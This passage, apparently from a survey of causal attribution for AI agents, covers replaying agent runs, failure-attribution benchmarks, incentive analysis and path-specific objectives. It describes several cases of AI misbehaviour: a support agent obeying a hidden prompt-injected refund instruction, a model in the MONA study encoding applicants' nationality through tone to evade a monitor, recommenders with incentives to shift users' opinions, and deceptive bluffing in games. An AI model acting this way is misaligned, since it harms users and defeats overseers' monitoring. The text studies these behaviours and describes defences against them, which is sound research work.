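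Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how reliable the system is, and values outcomes the same way the system's designers do. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop doesn't by itself give that person a meaningful role.

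The measure depends on how predictable the operator's actions are, not on whether they make the outcome better or worse. An operator who ignores the system and flips a coin scores 1. An operator who checks every recommendation carefully and finds no reason to override any of them scores 0, as does one who approves everything unread. These last two would behave differently if the system made an unusual mistake. A path-specific effect could capture that difference, because it is measured by changing the recommendation and following the operator's response.

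Entropy also describes a pattern over many decisions, so the measure can't be calculated from a single event. It assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two measures for a single past decision. One starts with the probabilities a rational person would assign to the possible situations, given all the available information. It compares how far these are from the probabilities based on the system's information alone and from those based on the person's own observations alone. The score is 0 if the person's observations add nothing, 1 if the system's information adds nothing, and 0.5 if each source alone would lead to the same probabilities.

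The other measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was:

$$\frac{e^{U(\text{chosen action})}}{e^{U(\text{best action})}},$$

where $U$ is expected utility given what the person knew. An action one unit worse than the best scores 0.37. If we measured the same utilities in units ten times as large, it would score 0.90, so the result means little unless the scale of utility has been fixed in advance. This measure can help judge whether a decision was defensible, but it doesn't tell us how much the decision changed what happened.

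## Measuring contributions by replaying software agents

If an agent is a program, an engineer can often find out what a decision changed by forking the run. This means saving the system's state partway through, starting two copies from that point and changing one thing in one of them.

Forking also lets the engineer send different values along different paths. In the outage example, an agent and a payment service read the same configuration file, so no ordinary experiment can determine how much of the maintenance script's effect runs through the agent. With a fork, the engineer could process the same file with and without the script, then give one version to the payment service and the other to the agent. The engineer could then determine the agent's part of the effect from the share of these runs that end in an outage.

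### Which counterfactuals an experiment can produce

Experiments on people are more limited. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which counterfactuals an experimenter can sample directly from real cases, assuming that a case can go through each causal mechanism only once. For example, a patient who has reacted to a drug cannot react to a placebo instead. An antidote might reverse the reaction, but the patient may have developed a tolerance by then, so a second attempt is in effect an experiment on a new patient.

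Even so, besides assigning treatments at random, experimenters can alter what an agent observes. Suppose auditors suspect that an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage penalises red cars. Giving drivers cars of different colours would not isolate this bias, because other road users may react to a red car and so change its speed. The auditors can instead edit the footage to make a blue car look red. The edit leaves the car's speed unchanged, so any change in the rate of tickets is a direct effect of the colour. This works even if something unrecorded, such as an obstacle on the road, affects both the car's speed and the decision to issue a ticket. Sending the floodgate agent a calm reading during a storm is the same kind of intervention.

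If experimenters could intervene separately on every arrow in the graph, they could sample exactly the counterfactuals that don't involve the same variable under two different conditions. An effect with a recanting witness can't be sampled this way because it involves the witness both with and without the cause. Running each condition on a separate group of patients doesn't help because, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes, the samples must also reproduce how the counterfactuals depend on each other within the same case.

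Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that calculation can't go beyond this limit either. Even data from every physically possible experiment doesn't determine the counterfactuals that nobody can sample, unless the analyst adds assumptions about the functions, such as noise monotonicity.

Software can avoid the limit because the once-only assumption doesn't apply to it. An engineer can rerun the same mechanism any number of times with the same code, inputs and random draws. But this works only for the parts the engineer controls. If an agent has emailed a customer, the engineer can't replay the customer's response, because the customer has already read the email. A website or a share price may also have changed since the original run.

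Mahale therefore proposes that a replay system refuse to rerun any tool with irreversible outside effects and log each refusal. The log should also record what each tool read from the outside world and when. The demonstrations in *Causal Agent Replay* avoid the problem by using mock tools, but an effect measured with a mock customer is only as realistic as that customer's replies.

### Five ways to change a step

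*Causal Agent Replay*, by Jaineet Shah, defines five interventions on a step of an agent's run:

- **Resample.** Draw the action again from the same model in the same state.
- **Force an action.** Replace the action with a chosen one.
- **Replace an observation.** Change the result that a tool returned.
- **Edit the context.** Change the message history that the model reads.
- **Change the policy.** Use a different model from this step onwards.

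After any of these interventions, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Repeating the intervention many times gives a range of outcomes to compare with the recorded one.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carried out the decision from the step before, though a developer reading the log might blame the call.

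Resampling is the basic tool for finding such decisions. It changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome depended on what the agent happened to choose. Its serious drawback is that resampling an early step also gives every later step a new random draw. A step with no influence on the outcome can therefore seem to matter, because a decisive later step may turn out differently.

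### Fresh randomness, shared randomness and pinned actions

Mahale separates three quantities that deal with the later steps in different ways. Let $y$ be the outcome of the recorded run, $a'_k$ a new draw of the action at step $k$, and $u_{>k}$ the random draws that the later steps used in the recorded run. The three effects are

$$TE_{\text{fresh}}(k)=E[Y\mid do(a'_k),\ \text{new draws at later steps}]-y,$$
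$$TE_{\text{shared}}(k)=E[Y\mid do(a'_k),\ \text{later draws}=u_{>k}]-y,$$
$$DE(k)=E[Y\mid do(a'_k),\ \text{later actions as recorded}]-y.$$

In the first two replays, the agent responds to the new action at step $k$. The first uses new random draws for the later steps, while the second reuses the recorded ones, a technique called common random numbers. The third measures a direct effect by pinning the later actions, meaning the agent repeats them whatever happens at step $k$.

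Subtracting the direct effect from the shared-randomness effect gives the effect through later actions, measured with the new action in place. The decomposition by Triantafyllou and colleagues measures this effect with the original action in place, so the two methods can divide the overall effect differently for the same run.

### A four-step test case

Mahale compares these quantities on an artificial run that is simple enough to solve by hand:

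- Step 0 returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, which also returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 is another step that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value 90% of the time and otherwise returns the opposite.

The outcome is the average of the values returned by steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, steps 0 to 3 returned 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

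| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, shared randomness | Direct effect | Effect through later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2: no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh randomness, step 0 has the same effect as the retrieval. Redrawing either one produces a new retrieval and tool call, so the average outcome is 0.5 in both cases. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every possible run, so more reruns would not separate them. Shared randomness separates them by reusing all the later draws. Redrawing step 0 then changes nothing else, so its effect is exactly zero. If we redraw the retrieval instead, it returns 0 half of the time and the tool call copies it, so the average outcome falls to 0.5.

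Fresh randomness can also separate the steps' contributions if we compare runs restarted from each step with runs restarted from the next. Runs restarted from step 1 have an average outcome of 0.5, and runs that keep the recorded retrieval and restart from step 2 average 0.95. The recorded retrieval therefore raised the expected outcome by 0.45. By the same method, the tool call raised it by 0.05, and the other two steps didn't change it. These differences are Pan and Schölkopf's measure of skill. They show how much each action changed the expected outcome when the agent took it, but not what would have happened in this particular run if the action had been different.

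#### When a decisive step scores zero

A step can score zero under shared randomness even if it influenced the outcome, though a step with no influence always scores zero. In the earlier example, the retrieval scores zero on the one run in ten in which the tool call reverses its value, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. The fresh-randomness effect is also zero there, because the recorded outcome is 0.5, the same as the average.

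In one sense the zero is correct, since a different retrieval would not have changed the outcome of that run. The cancellation is exact only because the two steps have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weights and found no exact zeros.

A step's measured effect can also be zero because the step never varies. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, resampling it would return the same value every time, so its measured effect would be zero even though it determines half of the outcome. Mahale describes such a zero as the absence of a measurement. An analyst should therefore report how often resampling changes the action. If it never does, forcing a different action would reveal the effect.

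#### Two rules for naming the cause

*Causal Agent Replay* deals with the problem of fresh randomness by looking for the point of commitment, the last step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect. After that step, the outcome is more or less settled. An alternative is to choose the step with the largest effect under shared randomness. Mahale applied both rules to 60 recorded runs of the four-step example. The point of commitment was the tool call in every run, while the step with the largest effect was the retrieval in 52 of them.

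Mahale regards both answers as defensible. A developer might add a final check at the tool call, because it was the last chance to change the result, but would look for the fault in the retrieval, because it made most of the difference.

Another weakness of the point-of-commitment rule is that its answer can depend on how many times the analyst reruns each step. Resampling the tool call changes the outcome by only 0.05 on average. With few reruns, the analyst might not detect this effect, and the rule would then choose an earlier step. More reruns make smaller effects detectable, so they tend to move the supposed cause later.

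Neither rule suits a failure that two steps cause together. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two separate steps both go wrong, which each does 30% of the time. If both went wrong in the recorded run, redrawing either one while holding the other fixed would lower the probability of failure by 0.7. These two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps would lower the probability by only 0.91. Shah therefore uses the Shapley value again, this time to divide the effect among steps instead of agents. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

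### Pinned actions the agent would rarely take

To find the direct effect of the retrieval, we keep the tool call at 1 even when the retrieval changes to 0. The tool call would return 1 only 10% of the time after that change, and 90% of the time when the redraw leaves the retrieval at 1. Mahale reports these figures separately because their average is 50%, and would still be 50% if the tool call copied the retrieval 99% of the time. If the agent would rarely have taken the pinned action after the change, Mahale advises treating the effect through later actions as a bound instead of an exact figure.

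An unlikely combination of values does no harm in the four-step example, because we know the outcome for every combination, but it may with a real agent. Suppose we change a search so that it returns another document, but hold fixed the agent's final answer, which quotes the original document. The result will depend on how a customer or an automated checker treats an answer that no longer matches its source, which may have little to do with how the search normally affects the outcome.

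Editing an agent's message history creates a similar mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that an error may have changed the world as well as the history. If an agent deleted a file by mistake and we removed the deletion from its history before letting it continue, the file would still be missing. The comparison would measure the effect of the agent knowing about the mistake, given the damage already done. To measure the mistake's total effect, we have to fork the run before the deletion.

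### Sharing randomness between runs that diverge

Reusing random draws is more complicated with a language model. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, which is a word or part of a word. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a random number from that range and picks the token whose interval contains it.

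In a replay with a different context, the same random number may produce a different token. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the recorded run, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the replay. B is as likely as before, but its interval has moved from 0.4–0.7 to 0.3–0.6. With the same random number, the two runs produce the same token 80% of the time.

A different method, maximal coupling, would raise this to 90%, the highest figure possible. It needs the token probabilities from both runs, which means recording or recalculating those of the original run. The gap between the methods can be much larger with a realistic number of tokens. Mahale tested pairs of artificial distributions for which maximal coupling gives the same token 82% of the time. Reusing the random number gave the same token 63% of the time with 32 tokens and 0.4% of the time with 100,000. Mahale has not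 tested the methods on a language model.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling, which keeps the runs as similar as possible but doesn't necessarily give the true counterfactual. Each way of pairing the draws amounts to a different causal model with the same token probabilities. Reusing the random number with a fixed list of tokens assumes noise monotonicity with respect to the list's order. To find what this particular system would have written with the same random numbers, we have to use its actual sampling rule. Maximal coupling gives the counterfactual for a system that changes its output as rarely as possible. The choice of pairing can change the estimated effect on a single run, but it doesn't affect the average outcome after an intervention when later steps get fresh draws.

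The software must also keep track of which draw belongs to which step. Many programs take random numbers from one long sequence. If the replay makes one extra call, every later step gets a different number from the one it had in the recorded run. The analyst would then measure the effect with fresh randomness while believing the draws were shared. To prevent this, Mahale proposes generating each number only from the identity of the run, the step and the repetition.

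### Checking that a replay is faithful

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt even without deliberate randomness. Setting its temperature to zero makes it choose the most likely token every time, which should always produce the same text. But Mahale reports that in 2025, Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at the 103rd token.

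They traced the differences to the server, which processes requests from many users in batches. The number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, which can change which token is most likely. When they used software whose results didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. An exact replay may still fail on different hardware or with a different software version.

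Mahale therefore suggests rerunning a case unchanged and not reporting any effect smaller than the differences that appear. *Causal Agent Replay* reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. Shah observes that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed does replay exactly.

The environment can also cause a replay to differ. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from an agent benchmark whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that it could not cause any differences. From each state, they compared how the original run continued with how identical snapshots continued when restored into processes with the same random seed.

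| | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| States in which restored copies differed from each other | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States in which restored copies differed from the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had saved everything except the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so they matched each other but not the original. An engineer who compared only the copies with each other would have concluded that the replay was exact.

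Checking only the final result would not have revealed the problem either, because the program retried failed tools and its final score was the same every time. It isn't known whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real agent, which might respond to a failed tool by trying something else.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that every study of this kind publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run needs an exact replay, while a claim about average effects needs only the same distribution of outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier study that had published such a certificate. Few studies replay from a saved state at all. When two language models classified 41 papers on agent failures, one identified a single paper that restored a working state partway through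 a run and continued the same agent, and the other identified three.

### Errors that enter through memory

A wrong answer from a chatbot can cause further errors in two ways. The chatbot may store the answer in its long-term memory, or the user may believe it and ask a follow-up question based on it. In August 2026, Xiao, Wang and colleagues separated these paths by forking conversations in *When Errors Become Memories*.

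The experiment used 144 conversations of 15 turns each, in which another language model played the user. The third turn had two prepared answers, one correct and one incorrect, that differed in a single fact. The program that updates the memory and the simulated user could each receive either answer, which gave four versions of each conversation: one with no error, one with the error only in memory, one with the error only in what the user saw, and one with both. This design avoids the recanting witness problem because the two values travel along separate arrows that start at the answer itself.

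The error soon appeared less often in ordinary replies. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two chatbots, sending the error along both paths raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 percentage points one turn later, but by only 4 points after 12 turns. The effect was larger when the chatbot was asked directly about the fact, with the share of wrong replies rising by 94 points one turn after the error. In general, errors that entered through memory lasted longer than those that entered through the user's next question.

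The researchers also tried correcting the error three turns after it occurred. The table gives the average increase in the rate of wrong replies to direct questions from then on, compared with conversations that never contained the error.

| Correction | Excess rate of wrong replies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
| Conversation history only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
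| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

This is good evidence that, in this system, cleaning the memory is more effective than correcting the conversation. But the comparison somewhat favours the memory path, because Xiao and colleagues kept only conversations where the error had entered the memory (125 of the 144 for this chatbot). They did not require the error to have affected the user's next question. In ordinary use, some errors would never reach the memory.

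Each of these is also the effect of an error entering at a particular point, not of everything that later passes through memory. A false memory at turn 4 can lead to a wrong reply at turn 5, which can change the user's question at turn 6. Xiao and colleagues count all of this as part of the memory path. How long the error lasts also depends on the type of memory. The error gradually disappeared in a system that rewrites its memory after every turn, but it persisted in one that stores each exchange as a separate entry.

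### Repairing a step and blaming it

Another way to look for the cause of a failure is to replace a step and see whether the agent then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write three corrected versions of each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The method found repairs for 42.7% of failed runs across four benchmarks. But it re-executed the runs on only one of these, a set of programming tasks. On the other three, it relied on a prediction of how the run would have ended.

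A successful repair doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the same action. A good correction at almost any point might also make the run succeed. For example, replacing an agent's last step with the right answer would count as a repair even if the mistake occurred much earlier.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested for both possibilities in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The study audits methods that score each step of a run by how much it contributed to the result. Developers use such scores to train agents and to decide where to intervene after a failure.

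Zhang first checked whether replay gives consistent measurements. The study took four points from each of 43 runs and compared the action the agent took with four alternatives. For each action, the agent completed the task 16 times with fresh randomness. Zhang then repeated the procedure independently, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

The sizes of the effects in the two sets had a correlation of 0.736, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.330. This may be because a few steps had large effects in both sets, while most effects were too small to rank reliably. Only 3 of the 172 points had effects whose uncertainty range excluded zero. The rankings agreed better within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.6, although Zhang could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 runs.

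Zhang then used 30 failed runs to test whether the scores help choose where to intervene. Each scoring method picked one of four points in each run. At that point, Zhang chose the alternative action that had done best in the first set of continuations and measured its success in the second set. For two of the methods, one based on the agent's confidence and one on a measure called implicit credit, this raised the success rate by 8.54 percentage points compared with repeating the original action.

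Applying the same procedure at a randomly chosen point worked almost as well. The two scoring methods beat it by 3.33 points, with an uncertainty range from −2.1 to 13.3. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from trying several actions and keeping the best, rather than from knowing which step was at fault. The audit covered only 30 failures and one fairly small model, so its results don't rule out that the scores help. But they show why a repair rate needs to be compared with the rates from repeating the same action and from intervening at a random point.

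### Judging from transcripts

Most tools for finding the cause of an agent's failure have a language model read the transcript and name the step it considers responsible, without rerunning anything. They are usually tested on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 annotated failures of multi-agent systems. When it appeared, the best method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

Accuracy has risen a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map how each step draws on earlier ones and then trace the failure back through the map. In October 2026, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of cases and the responsible agent in 72.3%. The same model found the exact step in only 17.9% of cases when it just read the whole transcript. But the gap is much smaller when any answer within three steps of the right one counts, with 71.7% for the mapping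 method and 68.5% for reading alone. Reading alone is therefore enough to find roughly the right part of the run, and the map mainly helps to choose the exact step.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently do better on Who&When if they only read the transcript.

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, uses replay to create its test cases. Its developers repeat a successful run exactly up to a certain step, insert one error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if it now fails. This produced 12,326 failures with a known error location. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of the 300 text-based cases they tested, compared with 69.7% for simple reading.

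The same model and simple method therefore score 17.9% on one benchmark and 69.7% on the other. An inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes itself, and people may disagree about which step is to blame for a natural failure. The 80.3% figure is probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on natural failures.

Some labels in the newer benchmark could also be wrong. If the agent's later steps are random, a harmless change could be followed by a failure that occurred by chance, and the run would still pass the filter. Reusing the random draws or repeating each continuation several times would guard against this.

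Both benchmarks also test something narrower than an agent's contribution. The correct answer is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which depends on the mistake's total effect and not on the paths that effect took.

Transcripts can mislead even about total effects, because they show only what tends to accompany a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a collection of attacks on AI agents. Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through a response from an online service. This doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to this route, because 84.6% of the tasks in the collection used it. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success through this route were 1.15 times the odds through local files, with an uncertainty range from 0.63 to 2.02.

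## Contribution, agency and the incentives of trained agents

Suppose a storm washes a rock into a drainpipe, and the rock happens to be the right size to block it. Almost all of the storm's effect on the flow of water then runs through the rock, but the rock is not an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use a rock like this to explain the difference between agents and other things. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

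### The adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. It would find the cheese only 30% of the time by choosing left. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time instead, these figures would swap, and a mouse that had learned this would choose left.

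The change has to last many trials so the mouse can learn about it. To find out what the adaptation is for, the experimenter can also make the chance of finding cheese the same in both squares. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, because its position mattered only for reaching the cheese.

When we calculate a path-specific effect, we change what reaches the agent but keep its policy fixed. The adaptation test changes the consequences of the agent's actions and checks whether its policy changes. Either result can be positive without the other. For example, the thermostat described earlier offset 9.5 of the 10 degrees of cooling, but it fails the adaptation test because it would still switch the heater on in cold weather if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

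The floodgate example is the opposite case. An agent trained only to prevent floods would always open the gate, because opening it helps in any weather, so none of the storm's effect would run through the agent's response. But if engineers retrained the agent in a town where open gates cause floods, it would learn to keep the gate shut.

This example relies on retraining. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy can't adapt. For the same reason, they count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that designed it.

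Language models complicate this because they can learn some things from a prompt, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. If a model reads that a tool now deletes files instead of archiving them, and stops using the tool, it has adapted without any change to its weights. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, based on how quickly and effectively a system adapts and to which changes. The test alone doesn't specify how much adaptation is enough or how long to wait for it.

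### Incentives to respond and to control

We can also ask what an agent's training rewards. Everitt and colleagues do this with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that mark the agent's decision and its utility, the quantity it is trained to maximise. The agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy responds to that variable.

In one example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades, but gender doesn't. If the school is informative, the most accurate predictor has to use it, so its predictions respond to race even though race isn't one of its inputs. There is no response incentive on gender, because a predictor can ignore gender without losing accuracy. Removing the school from the inputs removes the response incentive on race.

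An instrumental control incentive concerns what the decision affects. Suppose a recommender system earns a reward for clicks, and the posts it shows affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Let $U$ be the number of clicks, $X$ the user's opinions, and $X_d$ the opinions the user would have after seeing posts $d$. There is a control incentive on the user's opinions if, under every optimal policy and given what the system observes,

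$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U]$$

for some choice of $d$. This means that clicks would change if the user had the opinions that other posts would have produced, but still saw the same posts. The difference is a natural indirect effect, with the agent's decision as the cause and part of the environment as the mediator.

Such an incentive is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The graph doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

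### Intended outcomes and side effects

An agent can cause an outcome without acting for the sake of that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under their test, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he would get the money anyway, but he would still start it if Alice's car would be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

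Intention differs from a control incentive, although both require the same kind of path in the graph. Suppose a surgical robot operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies. The robot had an incentive to control whether the patient survived, but it didn't intend the death. Withholding surgery was a worse option than surgery with some chance of success, even though it would also have led to death.

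This definition depends on the agent's beliefs and goals, which may be unknown. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many positions no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it.

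The result for the first agent doesn't rule out that the coin was one of several reasons. Checking every combination of outcomes would settle this, but Ward and colleagues consider that infeasible.

### Rewarding only some of the paths

If an unwanted incentive comes from a particular causal path, developers can try to leave that path out of the reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate state", meaning parts of the environment that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action, such as a user's political beliefs. Developers may not be able to say which beliefs a user should have, but they can try to remove any incentive for the agent to change them.

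A path-specific objective scores an action $a$ by

$$E[U_{a,Z_{\bar a}}],$$

where $Z$ is the delicate state and $\bar a$ is a default action. This is the reward the agent would get if it took action $a$ but the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action. Apart from a constant, it is the natural direct effect of the action, with the delicate state as the mediator.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water.

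| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, no reward | No reward |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. To give it a path-specific objective, we take these steps:

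- **Choose the delicate state.** Here it is the person's position.
- **Cut the paths to it.** In the model that calculates the reward, remove every arrow through which the agent's actions could change the person's position.
- **Set a reference value.** In this case, we use the person's current position, which is on the path.
- **Score each plan.** In the modified model, barging doesn't move the person, so barging and then taking the short path earns nothing. Taking the long path earns 1.

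The trained agent takes the long path. If the person later falls into the river for some other reason, the new position becomes the reference value, and the agent takes the short path. The agent can therefore respond to changes in the delicate state, but causing them does not increase its objective.

This example is simple enough to score both agents with a corrected reward that includes a penalty of 11 for barging. The ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it averaged 0.9 because it sometimes barged by accident.

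#### Choosing the reference value

Farquhar and colleagues compared three ways of setting the reference value in a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and users who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty.

| Reference | Preferences in the modified model | What developers need |
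|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Develop as they would with random recommendations | A good simulator and a trustworthy default policy |
| Rule for natural change | Shift slightly towards each user's favourite topic at every step | Knowledge of how preferences normally change |
| Fixed state | Stay at their initial values | A record of those values, and little expected change |

The reference value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the agent could gain by changing that value. If developers used the preferences that the recommendations produce as the reference value, they would be training the agent on the ordinary objective again.

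All three methods slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and the default policy worked slightly better than the others. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. An accurate recommender often shows people topics they already like, which in this simulation strengthens their preferences. The objective neither rewards nor penalises changing preferences.

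A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove. For instance, the posts that a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's beliefs would still show those posts.

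### Errors in the causal model

The objective also depends on having the right causal graph. Everitt and colleagues had suggested a related design that rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, instead of actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's changed opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to control them.

Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt and Farquhar, reply that this depends on how developers build the user model. If they train it on past clicks, its predictions may include the extra clicks that come from changing people's opinions. The recommender's policy would then depend on how people's opinions react to posts, and that kind of adaptation suggests goal-directed influence. The same diagram could describe this system or a safer one whose user model predicts only what the original user would click,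 so it can't establish safety unless the developers also check how the user model was obtained.

Even if the graph is right, a recanting witness can leave the objective undetermined when the agent's actions have effects beyond the next step. In the recommender example, how often a user visits affects clicks directly, and also affects the user's preferences by changing which posts they see. Calculating the objective requires the number of visits under the new recommendations for the first path and under the default ones for the second. A trusted simulator can supply both numbers, but experiments on real users can't.

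Farquhar and colleagues argue that an inaccurate reference value still removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But an inaccurate value can make the agent perform worse. A recommender trained with badly outdated preferences may learn to suggest posts that users no longer want.

Cutting a path also removes any useful influence along it. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this in two simple games. In the first, a player who is either strong or weak chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent then chooses whether to attack. A weak player gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for avoiding an attack, so a bluff that prevents an attack scores higher than an honest retreat that leads to one. When the researchers removed the effect of the player's choice on the opponent, the player learned to be honest.

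In the second game, one player knows a number and earns points only by influencing the other player's guess. Removing that path left the first player with nothing to learn from, so it did not learn to report the number honestly either. Another method, which checks each new policy for deception before accepting it, produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and the tested version checks every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems.

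### Language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use a related method to stop language models from learning harmful multi-step plans. They score each action by its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and ignore the rewards that later steps actually earn. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives to control all of them.

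In one test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. Since the decision step received only the rewritten text, the swap must have affected performance through the model's wording. With MONA, swapping nationalities made little difference.

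The problem came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with a frozen decision-maker's output on the rewritten application. The model learned to influence that decision-maker through tone. Like the reference value in a path-specific objective, the overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

MONA doesn't prevent a model from gaining undeserved reward in a single step, for example by flattering a user or misleading the overseer. It may also stop a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Even with the incentive removed, the model may still carry out a harmful plan for other reasons.

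*Resist and Update* (July 2026) presents a method for reducing flattery and other responses to pressure in single answers, without retraining the model. The method finds patterns in the model's internal activity that carry its answer, confidence and caveats. It then removes the pressure from the context and uses the model's own report there as a reference. The aim is for answers to change in response to evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. The method worked on three model families and carried over to an existing sycophancy benchmark. The experiments showed that the patterns are sufficient to control the model's reports, but did not rule out that pressure could still affect answers in other ways.

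## From causal contribution to responsibility

Suppose a hospital laboratory overstates how well a patient's kidneys work. An AI system reads the result and orders a double dose of a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds. A reviewer could make three different claims about the AI system:

- Its response carries part of the average effect of such laboratory errors on bleeding.
- In this patient's case, the error caused the bleeding through the AI's response.
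- The AI system, or someone who built or used it, is to blame.

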